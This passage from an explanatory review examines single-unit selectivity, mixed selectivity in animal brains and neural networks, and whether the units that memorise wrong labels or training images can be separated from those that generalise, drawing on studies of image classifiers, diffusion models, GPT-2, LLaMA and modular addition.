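The penalty on class selectivity might not affect a unit that detects curved edges, because such a unit needn't prefer any one class. The tasks also differ. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, which a network can easily spread over many units, whereas a language model has to track a huge number of features. Giving the most important features their own units could plausibly reduce interference between them, but Dravid's capacity model can't serve as evidence that isolating a feature improves prediction, because it assumes this.

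The best level of selectivity may also depend on the kind of new data a network is tested on. Ranadive and colleagues describe later work by Leavitt and Morcos, who found that reducing class selectivity made networks more robust to naturally occurring changes in images, while increasing it made them more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause mistakes.

The biggest difference between the studies is that Leavitt and Morcos tested cause and effect by changing selectivity and measuring the result, while Dravid and colleagues observed models that were already trained. In those models, the number of units, the quality of predictions and the selectivity of shared units all increase together. Selective units might improve the predictions, or greater size might produce both the selectivity and the better predictions. In their paper on falsifiable research, Leavitt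 and Morcos rate the existence of selective units as weak evidence that selectivity matters, because such units could form even if it did not.

A stronger test would train language models of several sizes with and without a penalty on selectivity, then measure how well they predict new text. The penalty could use the measure based on outgoing weights, since its gradient can be computed during training. If selective units help large models generalise, the penalty should worsen prediction more in larger models. If large models predict about as well with the penalty as without it, the selective units are probably a by-product of scale.

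## Does it help generalisation when one neuron responds to several things?

A neuron that responds to several things can help or hurt generalisation, depending on how it combines them. If it fires only for one combination, such as a red square, it helps the brain tell that combination from others but helps little with new ones. If it adds the effects of colour and shape, what the brain learns about red squares can carry over to red triangles. Neuroscientists call both kinds of response mixed selectivity. The variables a neuron mixes usually belong to a single task, unlike the unrelated features that share units in superposition.

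### Two colours and two shapes

Suppose an animal sees red squares, red triangles, blue squares and blue triangles. One neuron codes colour, with an activity of 1 for red and 0 for blue. Another codes shape, with an activity of 1 for squares and 0 for triangles. A later neuron can act as a linear readout, which responds if a weighted sum of these activities is above a threshold. A readout that learns to detect red by seeing only squares can give the colour neuron a weight of 1 and the shape neuron a weight of 0, with a threshold of 0.5. It will also be right about triangles, because the colour neuron responds the same way to both shapes.

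But no linear readout of these two neurons can respond only when exactly one of "red" and "square" is true, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Such a readout gives the neurons weights $a$ and $b$ and responds when the weighted total is greater than a threshold $t$. It must not respond to blue triangles, which give a total of 0, so $t$ can't be negative. It must respond to red triangles and blue squares, so $a$ and $b$ must both be greater than $t$. Then $a + b$ is also greater than $t$, and the readout wrongly responds to red squares.

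If each of the four combinations of colour and shape has its own neuron, a readout can compute XOR with weights of 1 from the red-triangle and blue-square neurons and 0 from the others. But if a readout learns colour from squares alone, the two triangle neurons are silent throughout training, so it learns nothing about them and identifies the colour of triangles only at chance.

There are codes between these extremes. Measure activity relative to each neuron's average, so that the colour neuron is at +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the shape neuron is at +1 for squares and −1 for triangles. Then add a third neuron whose activity is the product of the other two, multiplied by a strength $m$. This neuron signals XOR on its own. Suppose that a readout again learns colour from squares, weighting each neuron by how much its activity differs between red and blue. The third neuron also follows colour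 when every shape is a square, so the weights are 1, 0 and $m$. The readout's total is $1+m^2$ for red squares but only $1-m^2$ for red triangles:

| Strength $m$ of the mixed neuron | XOR signal | Colour signal on squares | Colour signal on triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When the mixed neuron has a strength of 0.5, the same three neurons support both XOR and a colour rule that carries over to triangles. Strengthening it makes XOR easier to read when the neurons are noisy, but the colour rule then carries over less well.

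### How sparse should a mixed code be?

Random connections produce neurons that respond to combinations, so nobody has to design a neuron for each one. Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013), in *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*, studied a layer of such neurons. In their model, separate sources of information, such as a stimulus and its context, feed into the layer through random weights. Each neuron fires if its total input is above a threshold, and a linear readout learns from the layer. They varied the coding level, the fraction of inputs that a neuron responds to. A higher threshold gives a lower coding level and so a sparser code.

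A simplified calculation shows why the coding level matters. If each neuron adds up many randomly weighted inputs, its total follows a bell curve. We can then work out what share of the neurons that respond to one input also respond to another:

| Coding level | Same input with noise (correlation 0.9) | Different but related input (correlation 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 67% |
| 10% | 69% | 32% |
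| 1% | 54% | 13% |

A sparser code separates related inputs better, but it makes responses to noisy versions of the same input less consistent. At a coding level of 1%, about ten neurons in a layer of 1,000 would be active for each input, and noise would silence nearly half of them.

Barak and colleagues found that the best coding level depended on the task, but was close to 0.1 in all the realistic cases they analysed. They defined generalisation as responding consistently to noisy versions of an input, which is less demanding than applying a colour rule to a new shape. The coding level they found best may not be best for that kind of transfer.

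*Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (Parnas, Manoim and Lin, 2024) reviews a circuit in the fruit fly that is much like this model. Odours activate projection neurons, which connect mostly at random to about 2,000 Kenyon cells in the mushroom body, the fly's centre for associative memory. A Kenyon cell needs several active inputs at once to fire, and an inhibitory neuron keeps overall activity low. In one set of experiments, odours activated an average of 59% of the projection neurons but only 6% of the Kenyon cells.

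Kenyon cells pass their signals to a few output neurons that drive approach or avoidance. When an odour comes with a punishment, dopamine weakens the connections from the active Kenyon cells to the output neurons that drive approach. Sparse activity keeps this memory specific to the odour. If each odour activates 6% of 2,000 Kenyon cells, or 120, an unrelated odour would activate only about seven of the same cells by chance. If each odour activated 59% of the cells, the unrelated odour would activate 59% of those with weakened connections, so most of the weakened connections would also affect the fly's response to it.

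Experimental evidence supports this explanation. When researchers removed the feedback inhibition, Kenyon cell activity became less sparse and flies were worse at learning to tell similar odours apart.

A code with one cell per odour, as in the grandmother cell scheme, would have low capacity and generalise poorly. It would also miss an odour whenever that cell failed to fire, and the responses of the fly's Kenyon cells do vary from one exposure to the next. In the fly, similar odours instead activate overlapping sets of Kenyon cells, which is useful because most natural smells are complex mixtures.

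The same Kenyon cells can support both discrimination and generalisation, depending on what the fly has learned and how researchers test it. Parnas and colleagues describe experiments in which larvae learned to tell two similar odours apart if one came with a reward and the other without. Larvae that met only one of the odours in training generalised to the other. Adult flies that had learned to avoid one odour also avoided a similar one when the alternative was an unrelated odour, but they distinguished the two similar odours when choosing directly between them.

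### Linear and nonlinear mixing

Mixed selectivity can be linear or nonlinear. A neuron mixes colour and shape linearly if its response to the combination is the sum of a colour effect and a shape effect. It mixes them nonlinearly if the effect of one depends on the other. Here are invented firing rates, in spikes per second:

| Neuron | Red square | Red triangle | Blue square | Blue triangle | Effect of red on squares | Effect of red on triangles |
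|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Linear mixing | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Nonlinear mixing | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

Linear mixing lets a colour rule carry over from squares to triangles, since red adds 4 spikes per second to both. But it can't make XOR readable, however many such neurons there are, because any weighted sum of their activities is still a weighted sum of colour and shape. For this reason, many researchers use "mixed selectivity" to mean only the nonlinear kind. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, linear mixing lacks the advantages of nonlinear mixing and has appeared only marginally in recordings.

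Nonlinear mixing can also make a code more reliable. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, considered stimuli with $K$ features, each of which can take $n$ values. In their codes, each neuron responds to one combination of values for $O$ of the features. $O$ is 1 for a code without mixing and $K$ for a code in which each neuron responds to one complete stimulus. The number of neurons $D$, the energy $P$ and the distance $\Delta$ between the two most similar responses are

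$$D=\binom{K}{O}n^{O},\qquad P=\binom{K}{O},\qquad \Delta^2=2\binom{K-1}{O-1}$$

and so $\Delta^2/P = 2O/K$. With two colours and two shapes, this ratio is 1 without mixing and 2 with one neuron per combination. For the same energy, the mixed code therefore puts the closest responses about 1.4 times as far apart, and noise is less likely to turn one into another. Johnston and colleagues found that mixed codes often made far fewer errors than unmixed ones that used the same number of spikes.

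This is compatible with the finding that very sparse codes cope badly with noise, because the two results concern noise at different stages. Johnston and colleagues added noise to the neurons' responses after the stimulus had been encoded correctly, while Barak and colleagues were concerned with noise in the input, which can activate a different set of mixed neurons. Mixing takes many neurons when there are many features. Six features with ten values each need 60 neurons without mixing, but a million if each neuron responds to one complete combination.

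### How mixing changes as monkeys learn

If random mixing helps an animal learn which distinctions matter, and a simpler code helps it generalise, selectivity should change during learning. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, tested this by recording from two macaques from their first session on a task. The monkeys saw a colour, blue or green, followed by a shape, a square or a diamond. Only blue squares and green diamonds brought a reward, which is an XOR rule. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes still, but over five weeks they increasingly looked away early on unrewarded trials, which showed that they had learned the rule.

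The researchers compared 376 neurons from the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and control, with two models. The random model draws each neuron's preferences for colour, shape and the XOR of the two independently from the same bell curve. In the minimal model, neurons are strongly selective only for XOR, which is all the monkeys need to predict the reward.

A linear readout can extract colour, shape or XOR from the random model, but a rule it learns under one condition doesn't carry over to another. This is because colour and XOR are equally strong and cancel out on the new shape, as the last row of the table with the third neuron shows. In the minimal model, a readout that learns XOR from blue trials works perfectly on green ones, but colour and shape can't be read separately.

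At the start of training, the neurons' preferences were consistent with the random model. By the last of the four learning stages, they had moved away from it and towards the minimal model. Readouts of colour and shape became less accurate, as did readouts of the shapes' width, which never predicted anything. Readouts of XOR did not become less accurate. The two colours, two shapes and two widths make eight stimuli, which can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. Average readout accuracy over all 35 splits, called shattering dimensionality, fell with learning.

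An XOR readout also generalised better between conditions. But XOR predicted the reward, so the neurons might just have been signalling an expected reward. Wójcik and colleagues therefore introduced two new colours, pink and khaki, each of which followed the same rule as one of the old ones. They looked at activity before the shape appeared, when the monkeys could not yet know whether they would get a reward.

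At first, a neuron's preference between the two old colours was only weakly related to its preference between the two new ones (a correlation of −0.15). By the end the correlation was 0.37, and a readout trained to tell the old colours apart worked better on the new ones than it had at the start. Telling the new colours apart had not become easier, so the improvement came from how the neurons represented the colours, not from extra information. The monkeys also responded more appropriately in their first sessions with the new colours than in their first sessions with the old ones.

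When the new colours appeared, many neurons at first responded mainly to whether a colour was new or familiar. Their preferences became randomly mixed in the second stage and moved towards the minimal model only after that.

Learning reduced the variety of mixtures, leaving mainly the one that the task required, but it did not eliminate mixing. Whether a neuron counts as mixed depends partly on which variables the experimenter chooses. A neuron that responds only to XOR is selective for a single thing if we describe the task by its outcome, but it mixes colour and shape nonlinearly if we describe the task by its stimuli.

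This also makes sense of results from mice that might otherwise seem to conflict. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons for flexible navigation decisions*, Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023) trained mice in a virtual maze to remember a black or white cue and later turn towards the wall of the same colour. The side of the matching wall varied, so the mice needed both the memory of the cue and the view of the walls to choose the turn. Neurons that combined the two emerged as the mice learned, and they carried more information before correct choices than before mistakes. Learning produced mixed neurons here, but they again encoded the combination that the task needed.

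Neither study shows that a change in single neurons caused the animals to generalise. Wójcik and colleagues moved the electrodes between sessions, so they compared different samples of neurons instead of following the same ones. Kira and colleagues used light to silence parts of the cortex, which made the mice worse at the task, but each spot of light affected tissue up to about a millimetre away, not just the mixed neurons.

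A minimal code may not suit every task either. Some earlier studies linked high dimensionality to good performance, and Wójcik and colleagues suggest that differences in training might explain this. Their monkeys were trained on one complete task from the first day. In other experiments, animals learned a task in parts, or information irrelevant in one block became relevant in another. An animal that has to switch between conflicting tasks might do better to keep distinctions it doesn't currently need.

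### Linear mixing and social gaze

Qi, Dal Monte and colleagues (2025) present evidence that linear mixing matters in *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits*. They let pairs of macaques look at each other freely and recorded neurons in four brain areas of one monkey. They classified each glance by whether the monkey was looking at its partner's face or at an object, and by whether its social engagement was high or low. They estimated engagement from how often the monkey looked at the face and the object during each 100-second period.

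They then trained a readout to tell high engagement from low using only glances at faces and tested it on glances at objects, and vice versa. They also tested whether a readout for the target of the gaze carried over between high and low engagement. Both kinds of readout carried over in the amygdala and the anterior cingulate gyrus, but only one kind did in the other two areas, the dorsomedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortices. The areas that generalised best still kept all four conditions distinct.

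Only the amygdala and the anterior cingulate gyrus had more linearly mixed neurons than expected by chance. When Qi and colleagues left these neurons out of the analysis, generalisation became significantly worse in both areas. This is the closest the recordings come to linking a type of neuron with generalisation, but the neurons were removed only from the data. Silencing them in the monkeys' brains might not have changed the animals' behaviour.

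Linear mixing isn't necessary for generalisation in principle, because neurons that respond only to colour also support a rule that carries over to new shapes. Leaving out mixed neurons could reduce generalisation more than leaving out pure ones because each mixed neuron carries information about both variables. A fair comparison would leave out an equal number of equally well-tuned pure neurons, and a smaller drop in generalisation would then suggest that the mixing itself helps. The classification of neurons as linear is also uncertain, since a weak nonlinear effect can be too small to detect in noisy recordings.

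### Single neurons or whole populations?

Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that a mixed neuron "doesn't mean anything by itself" and becomes informative only alongside others. On this view, groups of neurons are the functional units of the nervous system. The table below compares two ways to encode the four coloured shapes with two neurons. In one code, each neuron has its own variable. In the other, each neuron mixes both variables linearly:

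| Stimulus | Colour neuron, shape neuron | Energy | Mixed neuron A, mixed neuron B | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 2, 2 | 8 | 2.83, 1.41 | 10 |
| Red triangle | 2, 0 | 4 | 1.41, 2.83 | 10 |
| Blue square | 0, 2 | 4 | 1.41, 0 | 2 |
| Blue triangle | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1.41 | 2 |
| Average | | 4 | | 6 |

Two neurons can mix colour and shape so that neuron A responds equally to red triangles and blue squares, and only neuron B tells them apart. The distance between any two stimuli can still be the same as when one neuron responds only to colour and the other only to shape. If it is, and noise affects all the neurons equally, a linear readout can learn and generalise equally well from either pair, even though the single neurons are tuned differently.

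Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024) take this approach further in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*. They derived a formula that uses a few geometric measures of the whole population's activity to predict how well a linear readout will generalise across related tasks. The predictions were accurate for both artificial networks and multi-unit recordings from the macaque visual system. In multi-unit recordings, each electrode picks up several neurons at once, so predicting generalisation did not require isolating individual neurons.

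Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, defend the study of single neurons. They accept that many arrangements of neurons can do the same computation, but argue that the one found in the brain isn't arbitrary. Firing rates can't be negative, and firing uses energy. With energy measured as the sum of the squared rates, the mixed code in the table uses 50% more on average, because its neurons need a higher baseline to keep every rate at zero or above. If the brain saves energy, it should use one neuron for colour and another for shape.

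That prediction depends on which stimuli occur. If only red triangles and blue squares ever appeared, the mixed code could use a lower baseline, and both codes would use the same amount of energy. Whittington and Dorrell similarly argue that separate tuning emerges only when the variables occur in a sufficiently wide range of combinations. The prediction also doesn't conflict with the energy advantage that Johnston and colleagues found, because they studied nonlinear mixing with a neuron for every combination and measured resistance to noise, whereas this example has linear mixing and a fixed number of neurons.

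Wójcik and colleagues found some evidence that energy plays a role. They trained artificial networks on the monkeys' task while penalising activity, and the units became selective mainly for XOR, as the prefrontal neurons did. Other pressures, such as noise, could have the same effect, so the similarity doesn't establish that the need to save energy shaped the monkeys' neurons.

The tuning of single units can also show which algorithm a network has learned. Whittington and Dorrell describe an XOR task in which a third input also reveals the answer. When the two classes differ a lot on this input, the network uses it directly and needs only two hidden units for the four training examples. When they differ only slightly, the network uses four units, one for each example. Whittington and Dorrell calculate that the change can be explained by which solution uses less energy. The difference should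 also matter for generalisation. A network that relies on the third input could classify a new example with unfamiliar values of the other two, while a network with one unit per example would have no unit that fits it.

Whittington and Dorrell's example from the brain is place cells, which fire when a rat is in a particular spot, and grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points across an area. Simple summaries of the two populations' activity look very similar, but the individual cells clearly differ. Knowing this helped researchers work out that place cells serve memory, while grid cells help animals learn spatial structure that carries over to new places. Whittington and Dorrell concede that other population analyses would also separate the two, and call their own comparison slightly unfair.

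Whittington and Dorrell's argument is about what researchers can learn from a neuron, so it doesn't conflict with the ablation results. A unit's tuning can reveal the algorithm even if the network has copies of that unit and would lose nothing without it. They say their thesis is far from proven. Most of their evidence comes from the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, where researchers can often say what the neurons are computing. Nobody yet knows the algorithm for vision, and most experiments that silence units have used networks that classify images.

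## Can the units that memorise be told apart from the units that generalise?

Units that memorise can be only partly told apart from units that generalise. Silencing about five units is often enough to make an image classifier lose a wrong label it has memorised, and researchers can steer memorisation into chosen units during training. But in networks trained in the usual way, the units that memorise often seem to carry parts of the general rule as well. In a network that adds numbers, removing part of every unit's weights recovered the rule far better than removing whole units did.

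### The units behind a wrong label

A network can reproduce a wrong training label only by memorising it. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and looked for the parts of the network that memorised the wrong labels.

Earlier work had suggested that memorisation happens in the last few layers. To test this, one layer of a network trained on some mislabelled images was reset to its random starting weights, and that layer alone was retrained on correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the wrong labels it had memorised, although the retrained layer had not seen them since its reset. The rest of the network must have held the information, so none of these layers was essential for storing it.

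They then searched for individual units, taking one training image at a time:

1. Use gradients to estimate which unit matters most to the network's answer for this image and least to its answers for a random batch of other images.
2. Set that unit to zero and leave it there.
3. Repeat until the network changes its answer for the image.

The search looked for units whose removal would change the network's answer to an image. It used the average output over five slightly noisy versions of the image, so that the result would not depend on quirks of one exact picture. The test covered 1,000 mislabelled images and 1,000 correctly labelled ones, in a nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. Changing the answer required removing an average of 5.1 units for the mislabelled images and 15.7 for the correctly labelled ones. More than 90% of the mislabelled images needed fewer than ten. Removing the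 units found for mislabelled images also did less harm to accuracy on other images than removing those found for correctly labelled images. The units for both groups were scattered over similar layers.

The count may be low because the network's answer has only a small lead over the runner-up, rather than because those five units store the label. Suppose that each removal reduces the lead by 0.5. The answer for a correctly labelled cat with a lead of 7.8 will change after 16 removals. A cat mislabelled as a frog might have a lead of only 2.4, because everything the network has learned about cats counts against the label, and its answer will change after five. The two answers could still be spread over equally many units. Comparing images with equal leads would show how much of the difference in counts is due to the lead.

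Either way, the count can help find labelling mistakes. It correctly ranks a mislabelled image against a correctly labelled one about 89% of the time, compared with 87% for a method based on how early the network learns each image and 93% for one based on how soon the network forgets it.

### Example-tied dropout

Maini and colleagues also found a way to choose in advance which units will memorise. With ordinary dropout, an image sooner or later trains all the units, but example-tied dropout gives each image the same units every time:

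1. In each layer, pick a fixed share of the units to be general units, which are always active.
2. Give each training image a small, fixed selection of the remaining units. These are its memorisation units.
3. Whenever the image comes up in training, activate the general units and the image's own memorisation units, and silence the rest.
4. After training, silence all the memorisation units permanently.

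For example, a layer with 100 feature maps might have 40 general units and 60 memorisation units, with each image assigned 20 of the 60. Nobody has to know which labels are wrong, because every image gets memorisation units. All the images train the general units, so features that help with many images build up there. Other images don't reinforce a single wrong label in this way, but the network can memorise it in the units that fewer images share.

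The table shows accuracy before and after silencing the memorisation units. For mislabelled images, giving the wrong label counts as correct:

| Dataset | Correctly labelled training images | Mislabelled training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

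The result for mislabelled images is well below the 10% expected from guessing, so the network rarely gives the wrong labels it was trained on. Networks trained with ordinary dropout, or with a similar share of their weights removed, still reproduced more than 99% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, the generalisation gap between correctly labelled training images and new ones also shrank, from 20.6 points to 8.1. Lower training accuracy accounts for 9.1 points of that 12.5-point fall, and higher test accuracy for the other 3.4. Most of the images responsible for the drop in training accuracy were ambiguous or unusual, or had wrong labels in the original dataset. Some theorists think that networks have to memorise rare examples to generalise as well as possible. If so, silencing memorisation units could do harm when the labels are clean.

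The experiment shows that a network can keep memorisation in separate units if its training is designed to do so, but not that ordinary training produces this separation.

### Memorised images in diffusion models

Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text prompt. Some prompts make them reproduce a training image almost exactly. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the units responsible in Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 500 prompts known to cause full or partial copying. They searched only in layers that feed the prompt into the image calculation.

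A diffusion model has no label to flip, so researchers needed another sign of memorisation. When a prompt is memorised, the model's first denoising step is similar whatever noise it starts from. The researchers silenced units that were unusually active for the prompt, and kept silencing more until the first steps varied about as much as they do for ordinary prompts. They then switched units back on, first by layer and then individually, to find which ones had to stay silent.

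The median number of units was four for exact copies and 21 for partial ones. For 28 prompts, a single unit was enough. For exact copies, silencing the chosen units reduced the similarity between the output and the training image, where 1 is a perfect match, from 0.83 to 0.09. Silencing the same number of random units in the same layers reduced it only to 0.80. Image quality on other prompts hardly changed, even with 750 units silenced. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) reported that different sets of memorised prompts led to very similar sets of units, and concluded that memorisation occupies a compact part of the model.

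Hintersdorf and colleagues warned that the units they had found trigger the copying, while other parts of the network carry it out. A later study, which shares several of its authors with theirs, supports the warning. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Dori*, tested whether inputs other than the original prompt could still bring back the images after silencing. They also tested Wanda, a method that removes individual weights:

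| Model | Images reproduced from the original prompt | Images reproduced from other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| After silencing the NeMo units | 20% | 99% |
| After removing the Wanda weights | 0% | 72% |

The intact model reproduced 98% of the images from their original prompts. The same search for other inputs almost never recovered images that the model had not memorised, so the search was not creating the copies itself. Silencing units therefore leaves the images in the model. It may still be a useful safeguard when people can only type prompts, because the other inputs were numerical codes of the kind that the model normally computes from text.

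Kowalczuk and colleagues then found 100 different inputs that all reproduced one image. The activity patterns for these inputs differed about as much as the patterns for 100 different memorised images. When they repeated the search for responsible weights with each input, the results overlapped about as much as they did between different images. The searches had therefore not found a fixed place where the model stored that image. This also weakens the argument from similar sets of units, since units that turn up for many images can hardly distinguish one image from another.

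Adjusting all the model's parameters worked much better than removing some of them. After the adjustment, other inputs could bring back only 2% of the memorised images, and the quality of the images the model generated did not fall.

### Steering a language model

In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) report separate sets of units for memorising and generalising. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch and fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2 (about 3 billion parameters) on two artificial tasks.

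In one task, the model must infer a colour. If Anna is a wolf, Ben is a wolf and Ben is green, the model should infer that Anna is green. But if the answer for Anna was always red in training, the model may answer "red" from memory. In the other task, the model adds four numbers. For ten pairs of numbers, such as 91 and 497, the training data gave a meaningless code instead of the sum whenever the pair came last. The researchers then combined these pairs with new numbers and counted a correct sum as generalising and the code as memorising.

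They stopped training when a model both memorised and generalised. On the addition task, the model at that point gave the code for 62% of test questions and the correct sum for 38%. They then looked for pairs of nearly identical questions, such as the same sum with its first two numbers swapped, where the model memorised on one and generalised on the other. For each unit, they calculated the difference in average activity between the two cases. The largest differences were in the later layers.

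To steer the model, they shifted the activity of the units that best predicted its behaviour, in proportion to these differences. Suppose that a unit averages 1.2 when the model generalises and 0.7 when it memorises. With a scaling factor of 2, they would add 1 to its activity to encourage generalising and subtract 1 to encourage memorising. The table shows how often the model switched to the intended behaviour:

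| Model | Task | Memorising to generalising | Generalising to memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Colours | 83.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-2 | Addition | 70.3% | 67.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2 | Colours | 65.9% | 50.9% |
| LLaMA-3.2 | Addition | 92.3% | 66.7% |

The units also worked in a second LLaMA model fine-tuned from a different random start, with success rates between 55% and 77%. Transfer between tasks was less reliable. Units found with addition turned memorising into generalising on 65.9% of the colour questions, but units found with colours did so on only 15.4% of the addition questions.

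These results show that the units' activity differs between memorising and generalising, and that changing this activity affects which of the two the network does. They don't establish that separate sets of units are responsible. Huang and colleagues ranked units by how strongly their activity correlated with behaviour, whether positively or negatively, so they used the same units to steer the network in both directions. A unit that is somewhat more active during one behaviour may be necessary for both.

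Their comparison with random units doesn't show whether the chosen units were special either. They shifted random units by random amounts, up to the largest shift used in the real experiment, and none of the model's answers then fitted either behaviour. This suggests that the random shifts broke the model. Smaller shifts, matched to those in the real experiment, would be a better test.

The addition task also fails to separate memorisation cleanly from generalisation, as it was meant to do. A model that answers with the code when 91 and 497 follow two new numbers is applying a rule, though a narrow and arbitrary one, to a question it has never seen, whereas memorising a random label for one picture involves no such rule.

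### Adding numbers with wrong labels

When a task has a known rule, researchers can check what each unit contributes. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They used half of the 12,769 possible questions for training and replaced up to 80% of the training answers with random wrong ones. The test questions kept their correct answers.

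The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit $m$ has a weight $u_m(a)$ for each possible first number $a$, a weight $v_m(b)$ for each possible second number $b$, and an outgoing weight $w_m(k)$ for each possible answer $k$. The score for answer $k$ is

$$\text{score}(k)=\sum_m w_m(k)\,\phi\big(u_m(a)+v_m(b)\big)+\mu_k$$

where $\phi$ turns negative numbers into zero and $\mu_k$ is a constant. The network gives the answer with the highest score.

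When such networks learn the rule, each unit's weights rise and fall in regular waves as the numbers increase. Waves suit this task because they repeat, just as the remainders do. The mathematics is simplest if $\phi$ squares its input instead. Suppose that a unit has the weights

$$u(a)=\cos(\theta a+p),\quad v(b)=\cos(\theta b+q),\quad w(k)=\cos(\theta k+p+q)$$

where $\theta = 2\pi\omega/113$. The whole number $\omega$ is the unit's frequency, meaning how many waves fit into the 113 numbers, and $p$ and $q$ are phases, which shift the waves sideways. Squaring $u(a)+v(b)$ produces the product $2\cos(\theta a+p)\cos(\theta b+q)$, which equals

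$$\cos(\theta(a+b)+p+q)+\cos(\theta(a-b)+p-q)$$

The first of these terms depends on the sum of the two numbers. Multiplying it by $w(k)$ gives a term proportional to $\cos(\theta(a+b-k))$, which is largest when $k$ is the correct answer. The leftover terms cancel when the network adds up enough units with the same frequency but different phases.

A single frequency is unreliable in practice. With $\omega=1$, the correct answer gets 1 from this term and the answers next to it get 0.998, so a little noise could reverse their order. If the network adds all 56 frequencies with equal strength, the correct answer gets 56 and every other answer gets −0.5, so the rule is reliable when it is spread over many units.

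In networks that square their inputs, waves like these provably separate the correct answer from the others by the widest possible margin. Nobody has an exact solution for networks that turn negative numbers into zero, but Liu and Lu found that their networks came close to the same pattern.

### Filtering every unit

Networks trained with heavy label noise answered new questions poorly. To test whether they had still learned the rule, Liu and Lu split each unit's weights into waves of different frequencies. They found the strongest frequency in the unit's outgoing weights and removed every other frequency from all three sets of its weights, without any retraining.

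The filtered networks had near-perfect test accuracy, even when 80% of the training labels were wrong. A network built from the deleted parts fitted many of the wrong labels but did poorly on new questions. The original network had learned the rule, but the parts that fitted the wrong labels outweighed it.

The wrong answers were spread evenly over 112 possibilities, which helps explain how the rule survived so many wrong labels. Each possible error, such as being 5 too high, affected only about 0.7% of the training questions, while the correct sum was still the label for 20% of them, 28 times as many.

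Filtering forces each unit into a single wave but doesn't set the phases of its weights. The waves add numbers correctly only if the phases of the incoming weights sum to the phase of the outgoing weights. In the trained networks the phases approximately matched, so training rather than the filter must have produced the match. It became less exact as the label noise increased.

A similar filter also helped a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, though the improvement was much smaller than in the simple networks. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in the transformer's output layer raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut the share of wrong training labels it reproduced from 100% to 36.8%. The paper dates from May 2026, and no independent replication seems to have appeared yet.

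### Sorting whole units

Liu and Lu also tried to divide the networks into units that generalise and units that memorise. They ranked the units in two ways. One used how closely a unit's outgoing weights followed a single wave. The other used a unit's strength, the largest effect it could have on any answer:

$$\text{strength}_m=\max_k|w_m(k)|\;\phi\big(\max_a|u_m(a)|+\max_b|v_m(b)|\big)$$

Strength has the advantage of not requiring the rule to be periodic. The researchers kept however many top-ranked units gave the best accuracy on a separate set of correctly labelled questions. They also found the smallest group of units, counting up from the bottom of the ranking, that could reproduce the wrong labels.

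In wide enough networks, the two groups did not overlap. Keeping only the top group improved test accuracy, especially when few labels were wrong, but by much less than filtering the whole network did. Filtering the top group helped further, but still not as much. The discarded units must therefore have contained useful parts of the rule, and the kept units must have contained some of the noise.

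An invented example shows why whole units are hard to sort. Suppose that each of 400 units adds 1 point to the correct answer's lead on a new question, along with random interference with a typical size of 15 points. The lead grows in proportion to the number of units, but the interference grows only with its square root, because some of it cancels out:

| Network | Lead from the rule | Typical interference |
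|---|---|---|
| All 400 units | 400 | 300 |
| 100 units kept, 300 removed | 100 | 150 |
| All 400 units, with 90% of each unit's interference filtered out | 400 | 30 |

Removing units makes this network worse, because interference is now larger than the lead. Units in real networks differ, so keeping the best ones can help, as it did for Liu and Lu. But if the rule and the noise share the same units, removing whole units cannot separate them completely.

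This is compatible with the finding that five units can determine whether a network outputs a memorised label. A few units can be decisive for one example even though they also contribute to the general rule, and the network can still apply the rule without them because many other units contribute to it too. An ablation experiment can therefore identify units that are necessary for recalling a memorised example, even when those units also have other functions.

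*Reason to Rote* (2025) describes a similar overlap in language models trained on four-digit addition and simple two-step reasoning with some wrong labels. The models still calculated the correct intermediate results when they gave a memorised wrong answer, and disrupting those calculations also disrupted the memorised answers. In the addition task, the models fitted wrong labels by slightly shifting their units' existing activity patterns.

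The order in which networks learn doesn't reliably separate the two either. Arpit and colleagues thought that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise later, but in the modular addition networks accuracy rose earlier for the wrong labels than for the correct ones. Liu and Lu suggest this comes from using the whole training set for every update, and they report the same order in an MNIST network. The MNIST evidence is weak because after one pass through the data the network reproduced about 11% of the wrong labels, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and by the next pass it was far better on the correct labels.

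Frequency filtering works because researchers know what the rule for modular addition looks like. They don't have a similar description for most of what a language model learns, so they can't yet filter its units the same way.

### Keeping the two apart during training

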